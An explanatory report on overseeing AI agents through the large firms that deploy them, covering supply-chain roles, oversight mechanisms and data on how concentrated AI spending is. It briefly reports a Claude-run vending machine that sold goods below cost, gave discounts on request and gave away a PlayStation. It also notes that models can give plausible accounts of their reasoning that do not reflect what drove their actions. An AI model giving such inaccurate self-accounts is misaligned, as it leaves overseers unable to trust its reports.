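# Overseeing AI agents through the large firms that use them

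## What does it mean to oversee AI agents through the firms that use them?

AI agents are software that carries out multi-step tasks on other computer systems with little human direction. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Businesses use them to write software, answer customers, screen job applicants and process paperwork.

Public oversight of AI has mostly focused on the companies that make it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places many of its requirements on whoever puts a model or system on the market, and California and New York have passed laws that place extra duties on large developers. Governments could also regulate the businesses that use AI agents. Spending on agents appears to come largely from a small share of business customers, and a government could require those customers to know which agents they run,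 keep them within limits, report harm and answer for it.

### An agent that pays invoices

The word "agent" has no settled meaning and no legal definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers, reports broad agreement only that an agent takes in information from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds that an agent plans several steps, with some independence, towards a goal the user sets. Taken together, these sources describe an AI agent as an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools and acting on other systems, with limited human direction.

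A large retailer might receive several thousand supplier invoices a week. With a chatbot, an accounts clerk pastes in an invoice, asks whether it matches the purchase order, reads the answer and decides whether to pay. With an agent, the work starts when the invoice arrives by email. The agent opens the attachment, looks up the order and the delivery record, and finds that the supplier has billed for 500 boxes when the warehouse received 450. It writes to the supplier, reads the reply, corrects the amount, instructs the bank and updates the ledger, and the clerk may never see any of this.

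The exchange with the supplier is an example of what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the agentic loop, in which an agent gathers context, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Neither a fixed payment script nor a single question to a chatbot involves this loop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots often cause harm through a person who acts on their output, while agents can cause it directly. A clerk may still notice a forged invoice that a chatbot missed, but an agent that misses it sends the money itself.

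How much damage such a mistake can do depends on the agent's action space and its autonomy. The action space is everything the agent's tools and permissions allow it to do, so an agent that can move money has a larger one than an agent that can only read the ledger. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent works without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the tools permit, and *How are AI agents used?* (2026) also traces it to how someone has configured the system. The retailer could use the same model and have the clerk approve every payment, approve only payments above €10,000, or just read a report at the end of the month.

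How autonomous today's agents are depends partly on whose scale one uses. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But Staufer and colleagues, who documented 30 widely used products at the end of 2025, place some business agents at the top of a five-level scale, where the user only observes. In six of the products, an event such as a new email could trigger a deployed agent that then ran with no human involvement during the task, as in the retailer's case.

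Agents can also go wrong gradually, over many small actions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation. The sums were trivial, but the case is awkward for an overseer because the same system did well in one workplace and badly in another.

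### From the developer to the supplier

The retailer's agent depends on several organisations. The first is the developer, a company that trains an AI model and makes it available. The developer controls the model's training and any built-in safeguards. It understands the model's general limits and known failures, but it does not know how this retailer buys boxes.

The intermediary comes next. It is a firm that builds a product on another company's model and sells it to others. Here, it might sell accounting software that includes an agent. It writes the agent's standing instructions, connects it to email and banking systems, and chooses the default settings. These defaults matter a good deal. Staufer and colleagues report that on HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where businesses build their own agents, actions require approval by default. Customers can change that setting, and agents that start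 automatically can run in the background without approval.

The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations. It grants access to the bank account, sets the payment limit and decides which clerk, if any, reviews what. It knows its suppliers, including which of them could not survive a missed payment, but it usually cannot see inside the model. Staufer and colleagues call a deployed business agent a joint product of platform and customer, in which neither fully controls or sees what the other contributed.

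The last party is whoever the agent's actions affect. A small packaging firm whose invoice the agent wrongly rejects, for example, knows that it has not been paid but has no control over the agent.

The chain is often more complicated than this. In many cases a separate company makes the banking connection, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that such toolmakers fall outside the AI Act's main categories. One company can also fill two roles. A retailer that builds its own agent on a licensed model does the work of both the intermediary and the deployer.

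Sources also use "deployer" for different parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the intermediary and "user" for the firm that uses the agent. The AI Act defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use (European Commission, *Article 3*). From here on, "deployer" has the Act's meaning.

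| In the invoice case | Reed and colleagues | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trains the model | Developer | Provider (of a general-purpose AI model) |
| Firm that sells the accounts software | Deployer | Provider, or downstream provider |
| Retailer | User | Deployer |
| Packaging supplier | Recipient | Affected person |

The Act's definition of a deployer does not refer to size, so it covers both a corner shop with one invoice agent and a multinational with thousands of agents. Legislators would have to create a category of "large deployers", meaning those whose use of agents or economic weight is big enough for a rule to single them out.

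### What oversight consists of

Oversight through deployers has two layers, in which the retailer oversees its agent and a public authority oversees the retailer. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, analyses the first layer as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party delegates work to another that has better information and may not serve the first party's interests. The standard remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that they will work well on software that acts extremely fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. They are more likely to work on a company, which has money to lose and managers to question. Much of the approach's appeal is that the authority can leave control of the software to an organisation that can respond to rules.

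In either layer, oversight has four parts. The first is rules set in advance. The retailer might forbid payment to any bank account that a supplier has changed in the past month until someone has phoned to check. IMDA recommends building such limits into the system rather than writing them into the agent's instructions, especially for higher-risk actions. For example, a bank connection that rejects payments above €10,000 prevents them more reliably than an instruction telling the agent not to make them.

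Rules for AI agents need to draw on continuous information, because an agent's risks change as it gains new tools and tasks. Gardhouse and colleagues criticize the AI Act for relying largely on reports that companies prepare before a system reaches the market. Reed and colleagues want human reviewers to have access to logs while the system is running. Any duty to keep records also has to account for a perverse incentive that Reed and colleagues identify. A firm that monitors closely produces evidence against itself and becomes obliged to act on what it finds, while a firm that barely monitors can plead ignorance.

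The third part is the power to intervene. For the retailer this means freezing the agent, recalling a payment or withdrawing access to the bank, and for the authority it means ordering the retailer to do so. Reed and colleagues hold that oversight is meaningful only where reviewers have visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. A clerk who receives 4,000 approval requests a day has the authority to refuse them but cannot review them all properly. IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, since a very low rate or a very short time may mean that they are approving everything without considering it.

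Finally, somebody must be accountable afterwards for explaining what happened, putting it right and, where the law requires it, paying. Reed and colleagues cite the Dutch tax authority, which used an automated scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. With agents, it is harder to explain an action than to decide who is to blame for it. A language model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that need not reflect what produced the action, so the retailer's logs may show that the agent paid a forged invoice without showing why.

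### The argument in six premises

The case for placing duties on large deployers is easiest to examine as a chain of claims. The first three are about where agents and their risks are found, and the rest are about what such duties could achieve.

1. A few firms account for most of the use of agents. Spending data are the main support for this, and spending can mislead. If a developer's biggest customers are intermediaries, their bills include the work of thousands of smaller deployers. The concentration would then lie in the middle of the supply chain, and the premise would be false of the firms that put agents to work.

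2. That concentration will last. Cheap, ready-made agents could undo it. All 30 products that Staufer and colleagues documented work with minimal configuration and no software engineering skill, because that was a condition for inclusion. They also cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Experimenting is a long way from heavy use, but if the many firms now trying agents increase their use faster than the heaviest users do, the premise fails.

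3. Risk follows use. For Gardhouse and colleagues, the risks of an agent depend on its environment, its tools and its permissions, and none of these is a measure of volume. A retailer might spend a fortune on agents that draft product descriptions while a ten-person payments firm lets one agent move its clients' money. If the second kind of case causes most of the harm, heavy use is a poor guide to danger. The premise could also fail because firms share models. Reed and colleagues warn that agents at different firms, trained on overlapping data and similar models, may converge on the same behaviour without any collusion. Risk of that sort does not sit inside any one deployer, however large.

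4. Large deployers can observe and stop their agents. This is false wherever the records or the off switch belong to someone else, or do not exist. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products and none for four that ran autonomously. Some business platforms offered only the choice of stopping every agent at once or withdrawing the deployment. These counts rest on public documents from 2025, so they may miss controls that vendors did not describe or have added since. Unregistered agents, which staff set running without the firm's approval or record, would count against the premise even where the official tools are good.

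5. A regulator can compel those firms to act. This takes both legal powers and people. Under EU law, Gardhouse and colleagues report, the national authorities that police products on the market can enter business premises and carry out unannounced inspections. Several of the remedies they list, such as recalls and warning labels, suit a product on sale better than an accounts department. Staff are scarce as well. A German draft law of 2025 proposed 100 full-time posts for the national body, and the EU's AI Office offers senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, against $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR, a private organisation that tests AI models. An authority that could demand a retailer's logs but had nobody able to read them would falsify the premise, as would a firm that ran its agents from beyond the authority's reach.

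6. Large deployers can do things that developers cannot. The retailer sets the payment limit and knows which suppliers are fragile, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a model's maker cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only in a particular setting with particular tools. They also hold that some protections, such as preventing a model from producing prohibited content, work more reliably in the model than in every product built on it. If most of the protections that matter were of that kind, deployers would have little to add. The same would be true if a developer that hosts its own model could learn enough from the traffic passing through it to spot a dangerous use and cut it off.

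Even if all six hold, they support duties on large deployers only in addition to duties on developers. To justify replacing developers' duties with deployers' duties, one would also have to show that a deployer can manage the risks of its agents without anything that only the developer knows or controls. Reed and colleagues reject that claim. They think regulation that focuses solely on the firms using AI is unlikely to achieve its aims, because some of the risks, and much of the knowledge needed to manage them, lie further up the supply chain.

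## How concentrated is the use of AI agents among firms?

No public count exists of the agents at work in each firm, so the premise that a few firms account for most of their use rests on indirect evidence. Researchers have measured adoption (whether a firm uses AI at all), intensity (how much it uses per employee or per active user) and share of total use (the fraction of developers' total sales that goes to that firm). The premise is about share of total use, but most published figures measure adoption or intensity. A supermarket chain that gives each store manager a chatbot subscription has adopted AI but uses very little of it per employee. Its total bill may still be larger than that of a start-up whose engineers run agents all day.

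### How many firms use AI

Estimates of AI adoption published in 2026 range from about one firm in five to nearly nine in ten. Bonney and colleagues (2026) estimate that 18% of firms use AI, based on a supplement to a US Census Bureau business survey. Those firms employ 32% of the workers covered. Among very large firms in the leading sectors, 50 to 60% use AI.

Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that adoption by this measure reached 56.8% in October 2026. The highest estimate comes from a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Benaich (2026) cautions in *AI adoption in 2026* that McKinsey counted respondents,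 not firms, and that 36% of them worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

Ramp's rate is three times the Census rate, most likely because Ramp sees only its own customers, who may be more inclined to buy new software than the average American business. The St. Louis Fed now republishes the series, and its FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overstates the result by taking it to mean that more than half of all businesses pay for AI. The same post notes that Ramp could also undercount adopters, because Ramp's index leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software. The retailer in the invoice example, whose agent came with its accounting package, could run that agent every day without being counted as an adopter.

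The sources mostly agree that larger firms are more likely to adopt AI. The FRED Blog notes that adoption is spreading fastest among large and medium-sized businesses, although industry matters much more than size, with information companies well ahead of restaurants and hotels. Ramp matched its payment records to workforce data for more than 21,000 US firms, and *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the adopters were already larger, employed more engineers and more often had venture capital funding.

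The most detailed study of adoption by firm size comes from OpenAI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's workplace product, to the financial records of US public companies. The median adopter had 2,934 employees and $2.3 billion in revenue, while the median non-adopter had 424 employees and $210 million. Companies in the top 5% by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest. The gap was 11.3 points when companies were ranked within their own industry, so it is not simply due to large companies clustering in industries where AI use is more common.

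The real gap between the largest companies and the others is probably wider than 9.8 points, because adopters make up only about 3% of the sample. To avoid revealing commercial information, OpenAI used only a random sample of its matched customers, 417 companies with usage data, and compared them with 11,784 companies it could not match. Some of these "non-adopters" may also use a rival's product. The study leaves out personal accounts and the API (application programming interface), which lets a company's own software send requests to a model. Leaving out the API is a serious omission for a study of agents, because a firm that builds its own agents would normally connect them that way.

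An overseer can learn little about concentration from adoption rates, because a firm with one subscription counts the same as a firm with ten thousand agents.

### How much each firm uses

Firms differ much more in how intensively they use AI. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* ranked businesses by AI spending per employee. In June 2026 the top 1% spent $7,449 per employee per month, about 655 times the median firm's $11.38. The top 10% spent $611.

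Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which gives the July figures, describes the $7,449 for the top 1% as the median within that group, so half of those firms spend more. Ramp's data cover more than 70,000 businesses, and 1% of those is about 700. If Ramp ranks only the businesses that pay for AI, as TechInformed describes the calculation, the group is closer to 400.

The figure for the top 1% varies from month to month because it covers so few firms. Ramp first put July at about $7,400, then raised it to about $8,000 when late transactions came in. The figure fell to $7,205 in August, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* attributes the fall partly to engineers' summer holidays and partly to falling prices. Kharazian reports that the figure had reached $10,200 by October. The median firm was then at $16.32, so the ratio between the two was 625, slightly lower than in June. A single month's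 rise or fall in the top 1% is weak evidence, but the ratio was above 600 in both June and October.

The Atlanta Fed (2026) surveyed firms beyond Ramp's customer base about how much they expected to spend on AI over the whole year. More than half expected to spend no more than $200 per employee, while the top 10% expected to spend at least $2,800. Ramp's median of $11.38 a month, or about $137 a year, is consistent with these results. The survey's simple average was $3,108 per employee, above the threshold for the top 10%, because a few firms planned to spend far more than the rest. The Atlanta Fed limited the influence of the most extreme answers before publishing its main table.

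OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks the company's business customers each month by the number of tokens they generate per active user. Tokens are the small units of text that developers use to count and bill the use of a language model. In June 2026, the top 10% of firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms (those between the 45th and 55th percentiles), up from 2.6 times in January. The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times.

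OpenAI describes the top group as "pulling away", but it recalculates the ranking every month. A firm that ran one huge project in June could be in the top 10% that month and out of it in July. The widening ratio shows that the gap between heavy and ordinary use has grown, but not whether the same firms are always in the top group. OpenAI also sells the product and uses the same page to advise customers on how to close the gap, so it has a reason to present heavy use as success.

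The top 10% of firms are 8 times as intensive as the typical firm in OpenAI's data, at least 14 times in the Atlanta Fed's and 54 times in Ramp's. Much of the difference comes from how the figures are calculated. OpenAI divides by active users, so a company where three people use agents and 3,000 don't use AI at all can rank near the top. Ramp divides by all employees, which would put the same company much lower. Ramp also uses the middle of the top 10%, while the Atlanta Fed's $2,800 is the least that a firm in that group plans to spend.

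Ramp's spending data also covers a wider range of purchases. TechInformed lists chatbot and coding-agent subscriptions, API tokens, and rented computing infrastructure, including the specialised chips that run AI models. A start-up that rents chips to train its own model could be among the heaviest spenders in Ramp's data without running any agents.

Large companies are the most likely to adopt AI, but in the ChatGPT Enterprise data they use it less intensively than smaller ones. Chatterji and colleagues found that, among adopters, companies with more employees had fewer messages, weekly users and tokens per employee. They suggest that this may be partly mechanical, because many staff at a large company have jobs that give them little reason to use ChatGPT. The finding covers only public companies and could change if API use were included.

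### How much of this is agents

Most of these figures mix agents with ordinary chatbots. Chatterji and colleagues' data run to March 2026, and ChatGPT and other non-agentic tools produced the overwhelming majority of the tokens over that period, so the study's results on large companies are mainly about chatbots.

By June the balance had changed. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex, an OpenAI agent that inspects files, runs commands and creates or edits documents, produced 63.3% of the tokens that organisations' users generated across Codex and ChatGPT in the four weeks to June 11. OpenAI gives almost the same figure, 64%, for its enterprise customers. The paper's sample includes smaller business plans as well as ChatGPT Enterprise, so it is not perfectly comparable with the earlier study, but such a large change within a few months suggests that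 evidence on who used AI in 2025 may be a poor guide to who uses agents now.

Only 17.3% of organisations' active users had used Codex during those four weeks, far fewer than the token figures might suggest. The two percentages imply that the average Codex user generated roughly eight to ten times as many tokens with Codex as the average ChatGPT user generated with ChatGPT. Agent use is therefore concentrated within firms as well as between them, and a company with thousands of AI users may have only a few hundred who use agents. More than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents working at the same time at some point each week.

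Tokens are only a rough guide to agent activity. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex used an external tool, such as a web search or a command on the user's computer, in 60.3% of its turns, and ChatGPT did so in 21.9%. Their measure of agentic use therefore includes some plain conversation in Codex and leaves out some actions taken in ChatGPT. They compare organisations' users with individuals and with OpenAI's own staff, but do not report how Codex use is distributed across firms.

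The rise of agents may nonetheless explain why the gap in intensity grew so quickly. OpenAI's ratio between heavy and typical firms tripled in the same months in which Codex overtook ChatGPT. Long, multi-step tasks need far more computation than answering a question, and OpenAI thinks many typical firms still use only simple chat assistants. If so, agent use is probably more concentrated than AI use as a whole, although only the developers have the records to confirm it.

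Heavy spending also does not necessarily mean that agents are working alone. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, examined which days businesses use tokens. Software that ran around the clock would use about 14% of its weekly tokens on a Sunday. The Sunday share for businesses was 9.8% at the end of 2025 and had fallen to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as for ordinary card purchases. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

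That is good evidence against software factories running through the night, but weaker evidence about how autonomously agents work. The invoice agent in the earlier example starts when a supplier's email arrives, and suppliers mostly send invoices from Monday to Friday, so it would follow the working week even if no employee ever looked at its output. An engineer could also set an agent a six-hour task on Tuesday morning and check nothing until the afternoon. Still, the weekly pattern shows that agent work tends to happen when people are at their desks, so someone is usually around to intervene.

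Kharazian reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Heavy spending in 2026 therefore mostly reflects software development, where testing can often catch an error before it reaches anyone outside the firm. Agents that deal with customers or move money account for less of the spending, and the firms that use them most may not be the firms that spend most on AI.

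### Where the 80% figure comes from

OpenAI and Anthropic get 80% of their revenue from businesses from 1% of customers, the figure most directly relevant to the premise. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* traces the figure to posts by Kharazian on X and LinkedIn. Kharazian repeated it in Ramp's newsletter in November, adding that the 1% are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

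The wording varies in ways that affect the meaning. PYMNTS refers to the top 1% of customers and to enterprise revenue, while the newsletter refers to 1% of businesses and to revenues. If "businesses" includes the 43% of Ramp's sample that pay nothing for AI, then 1% of businesses is the same number of firms as 1.8% of paying customers. Neither account explains the calculation. Ramp can see what its own customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the two companies' books, so the 80% is presumably a share of payments made through Ramp and would exclude any very large customer that does not use Ramp.

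Figures for Anthropic alone also suggest that spending is concentrated. According to the research firm Sacra, about 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. They accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Around 40 million smaller customers accounted for the other 26%. The 11,900 are only 0.03% of all customers, but most of the 40 million are presumably individual subscribers, not businesses. Sacra's figures therefore support the claim that a small group accounts for most of the spending, but they don't show whether that group is 1% of business customers.

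Sacra's estimate that API use brings in roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue does not confirm the concentration that Ramp found, though PYMNTS calls the two the same. The percentages match, but Sacra's is the share of revenue from one product, while Ramp's describes how few customers do the buying. API revenue could be 80% of the total even if a million firms each paid the same amount.

A more important confusion is that "the top 1%" can mean two different groups of firms. Ramp's $7,449 describes the top 1% by spending *per employee*, but the 80% figure should describe the top 1% by *total* spending, since that is what makes a firm a big customer. Ramp treats them as one group. Its September update tracks spending per employee and then remarks that the top 1% "drives the vast majority of enterprise revenues". Roytburg (2026), in the *Fortune* report *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the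 trillion-dollar AI boom*, combines the two measures in one sentence, saying that the top 1% of spenders provide about 80% of the revenue and had cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%. None of these accounts shows that the two groups contain the same firms.

They need not. The table applies Ramp's June rates to some invented firms.

| Firm | Staff | AI spending per employee per month | Monthly bill |
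|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer at the median rate | 100,000 | $11.38 | $1.14 million |
| Software company at the top 1% rate | 200 | $7,449 | $1.49 million |
| Start-up at the top 1% rate | 5 | $7,449 | $37,000 |
| Retailer at the top 10% rate | 100,000 | $611 | $61.1 million |

The 200-person software company outspends the first retailer, which has 500 times as many staff. At the median rate, a firm would need about 131,000 employees to match the software company's bill. The heaviest user of AI in an economy may therefore be a company that few people have heard of, and a rule that identified large deployers by headcount would miss it. The five-person start-up is also in the top 1% by intensity, but its bill is tiny compared with either retailer's. If a very large company moved from the median rate to the top 10% rate, it would outspend about forty of the 200-person software companies combined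 while remaining outside the top 1% by intensity.

Ramp's figures for spending per head also make it doubtful that intensity alone could produce the 80%. Suppose that 100 firms have the same number of staff, and that one spends $7,449 per head and nine spend $611. The first firm accounts for about 58% of what those ten spend, and for less once the other 90 are included. The calculation is crude because the averages within Ramp's groups are probably higher than the medians it publishes. But it suggests that the firms behind the 80% are larger than the typical firm in the sample, or include a few that spend far more than $7,449 per head, or both. Ramp could settle the matter by publishing how far the two lists overlap.

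Revenue is also an imperfect measure of use, because prices differ and change quickly. Roytburg reports that businesses paid an average of 48 cents per million tokens at OpenAI and 90 cents at Anthropic in September, so a dollar bought nearly twice as many tokens at OpenAI. Prices also differ between models from the same developer. In its first month, Anthropic's expensive Fable 5 model accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from the company and 11.4% of their spending, according to Ramp. The biggest customers' share of revenue therefore overstates their share of use if they favour the most expensive models, and understates it if they negotiate discounts or send routine work to cheap models.

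### Customers that resell what they buy

Even an exact list of the developers' biggest customers would differ from a list of the biggest deployers, because some of those customers are intermediaries. Two intermediaries, the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, were among Anthropic's largest customers in 2025. PYMNTS, citing VentureBeat, reports that they brought in about $1.2 billion when the company's revenue reached $5 billion, close to a quarter of the total.

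When a programmer at a bank asks Cursor to fix a bug in the bank's payment software, Cursor can pass the request to Anthropic's model and make the changes the model proposes. Anthropic charges Cursor for the tokens, and the bank pays Cursor for a subscription. Anthropic's records list the use under Cursor's account, even though the bank is the deployer. The same account can also include use by many other deployers.

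Ramp's data may count this work twice, once as the bank's subscription and again as Cursor's payment to Anthropic, if Cursor is also a Ramp customer. Intermediaries can also distort the figures for spending per employee. A 200-person company that sells customer-service agents pays for every conversation those agents hold with its clients' customers. With enough clients, it might spend $7,449 a month per employee even if its own staff use very little AI. Many venture-backed technology companies could fit that description, but Kharazian does not say how many of the top 1% do.

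PYMNTS reports that more than 9,000 organisations have each processed over 10 billion tokens through OpenAI's API, and that nearly 200 have passed 1 trillion. Here too, a trillion tokens could come from a bank running agents across its own operations or from a software company serving 50,000 small firms. OpenAI has not published its total token count either, so the share from those nearly 200 organisations cannot be calculated.

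It is unclear how much this weakens the premise, because the necessary figure is missing. Two intermediaries account for a quarter of one developer's revenue, which shows that billing data exaggerate the concentration among deployers but falls far short of explaining the whole 80%. The evidence supports the claim that a small group of customers pays most of the developers' bills. Similar concentration among the firms that use agents in their own operations is plausible, particularly given how fast the gap in intensity has grown, but nobody has yet shown it. Showing it would require joining the developers' records to those of intermediaries such as Cursor and GitHub, which know who their own customers are, and then removing the tokens that appear in both.

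## Do a few large firms carry most of AI's economic effect?

A firm's contribution to AI's overall economic effect depends on both its size and how much AI changes its work. If a five-person start-up doubled its output, that would barely affect the economy, however much the firm spent on AI per employee.

If a few large firms account for most of AI's economic effect, an authority that monitored those firms would see most of what AI was doing to output and jobs. It would not necessarily see most of the danger, because AI use that has little economic effect can still be dangerous. The idea that a few firms could have such a large effect comes from research on superstar firms, the few highly productive firms that take a large and growing share of an industry's sales. Most of that research predates generative AI.

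### How superstar firms grow

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, investigated why workers receive a shrinking share of national income. They used data for 1982 to 2012 from the US Economic Census, which the government carries out every five years. The data cover 676 industries in six sectors that make up about 80% of employment and GDP.

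For each industry, they calculated the share of sales that went to the four largest firms and to the twenty largest. They also used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' market shares and so gives large firms much more weight than small ones. On average, all three measures rose. In manufacturing, the four largest firms in an industry had about 43% of its sales, and their share grew by about one percentage point every five years. In retail, the four largest had 22%, but their share grew by 2.3 points every five years.

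The labour share is the part of a firm's value added (its sales minus what it pays for materials and other inputs) that goes to its workers. Autor and colleagues found that the labour share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. In manufacturing, a rise of 10 percentage points in the four largest firms' share of sales was associated with a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in the labour share. Outside manufacturing they had to use a cruder measure, payroll as a share of sales, but the relationship was negative in every sector.

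Between 1982 and 2012, payroll fell by 16.1 percentage points as a share of manufacturing value added, but the average surviving firm's labour share fell by only 2.9 points. The other 13.2 points came from surviving firms with low labour shares growing at the expense of the others. The effects of firms entering and leaving cancelled out.

An industry's labour share can fall even if no firm changes how it divides its income. Suppose an industry has two firms, one that pays 70% of its value added to workers and one that pays 40%. If each produces half of the industry's value added, the labour share is 55%. If the second firm grows until it produces 80%, the labour share falls to 46%.

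In Autor and colleagues' proposed explanation, the most productive firms can charge lower prices and so win more customers. As these firms grow, they can keep a wider markup, the gap between the price of a product and the cost of making one more unit. A smaller share of what they earn then goes to wages. Foreign trade, online price comparison and anything else that helps customers find the best seller and switch to it strengthen this process.

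Technology with a high fixed cost can have the same effect. Walmart invested heavily in systems for tracking its supply chain and stock, which smaller competitors arguably could not have afforded. AI agents might also favour large firms if most of their cost is in setup. The retailer in the invoice example only has to connect its agent to the bank and test it once, whether the agent handles 50 invoices a week or 5,000. Large firms lose most of this advantage if an accounting package includes a ready-made agent.

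Weak enforcement of competition law could also explain rising concentration. Autor and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because they see similar trends in Europe, where enforcement has been tougher, and because productivity grew faster in the industries that were becoming more concentrated. They also point out that high concentration does not mean lasting dominance, since the four largest firms' share of sales can stay the same for decades while different firms move in and out of the top four.

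### From one firm's gain to the whole economy's

Economists have a simple way to work out how much one firm's improvement adds to the economy. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, takes it from a 1978 result by Charles Hulten:

aggregate productivity growth = the sum, over all firms, of (the firm's sales ÷ GDP) × the firm's own productivity growth

Productivity here means how much a firm produces from a given quantity of labour, equipment and other inputs. If a firm with sales worth 3% of GDP becomes 10% more productive, it adds 0.03 × 10%, or 0.3 percentage points, to the productivity of the whole economy. That is a lot for one firm, since 1% a year would be good productivity growth for many rich countries. A firm with sales worth 0.003% of GDP would add only 0.0003 points from the same improvement, so it would take a thousand such firms to match the large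 one.

The formula uses sales rather than value added because a more productive retailer gets more out of everything that passes through its shops, including goods that other firms made. The weights therefore add up to more than one. Gabaix derives the formula for competitive firms, so it is least exact for the firms that matter most here, the superstar firms that Autor and colleagues describe, which have unusually large markups.

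Gabaix asked whether single firms can move a whole economy. The traditional answer was no, because one firm's good year offsets another's bad one. Suppose an economy has a million equally large firms, and each one's productivity typically swings by 12% a year, independently of the others. The total would then swing by 12% divided by the square root of a million, or 0.012%, whereas actual economies swing by around 1%.

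The argument fails because firms are so unequal in size. In the general case, the swing in aggregate productivity is the typical firm's swing multiplied by *h*:

*h* = √ [ the sum, over all firms, of (the firm's sales ÷ GDP)² ]

Squaring means that small firms add very little to the sum. A thousand firms with sales worth 0.003% of GDP each have the same total sales as one firm with 3%, but they add only a thousandth as much, because their independent ups and downs mostly cancel out. For a million equal firms, *h* is 0.1%. When Gabaix simulated a million firms with a realistic spread of sizes, *h* was about 12%, enough for a swing of 1.4%. In the United States in 2008, *h* was 5.3%, which gives a swing of 0.63% before firms adjust how much labour and equipment they use.

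Gabaix then looked at the 100 largest US firms, whose combined sales averaged 29% of GDP. For each firm and year, he measured how far growth in sales per employee differed from the average for large firms, and weighted the difference by the firm's sales. These firm-specific shocks accounted for about a third of the year-to-year variation in US output growth, which does not mean that the 100 firms produced a third of the growth. It is hard to be sure that a shock began inside a firm, since each large firm may react differently to general conditions, but Gabaix got similar results after controlling for conditions in each firm's industry.

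Agents could make firm size matter less to economic shocks. Gabaix's calculation assumes that each firm's good or bad luck is independent of other firms' luck, but Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that copies of the same agent at different firms may make the same mistakes. If a faulty update to a popular model made every user 1% less productive, the losses would not cancel out, and a thousand small firms would affect the economy as much as one large firm with the same total sales.

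### The firms behind productivity growth in the 2010s

McKinsey Global Institute's *The power of one* (2025) looked for the firms behind productivity growth, measured as real value added per worker. It studied 8,300 large firms in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, in retail, automotive and aerospace, travel and logistics, and computers and electronics. Fewer than 100 of them, which it calls Standouts, accounted for about two-thirds of the gains. The study mainly covers 2011 to 2019, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so it is evidence of how productivity tends to grow, not of what generative AI has done.

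The two-thirds figure is a share of the positive contributions only. In the American sample, 44 Standouts made 78% of the positive contributions, while 14 other firms made 57% of the negative ones. The concentration was weaker in Britain, where Standouts made 45% of the positive contributions. The sample excluded small and medium-sized businesses, which national statistics suggest contributed up to 30% of productivity growth in the four sectors.

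Part of the result follows from the definition. To count as a Standout, a firm had to add at least a hundredth of a percentage point to productivity growth in its national sample, so the group consists of the firms that contributed most. Their small number is still striking. An authority that wanted to watch such firms would have had to pick them in advance, and size would have been a poor guide, because McKinsey Global Institute found that large firms were as likely to drag productivity down as to be Standouts.

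Some Standouts would have been odd firms to watch in any case. A firm with low productivity could qualify by shrinking or closing, because this shifted employment towards more productive firms and raised average productivity. In a limited sample, about a third of the Standouts of 2011–19 were no longer Standouts in 2019–23, so a list made in 2019 would also have been partly outdated by 2023.

### What AI has done so far

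Early evidence on AI fits the superstar account. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Babina and colleagues of US listed companies from 2010 to 2018. The study found that large firms were more likely to adopt AI and to grow as a result, and that sales became more concentrated in the industries that invested more in AI.

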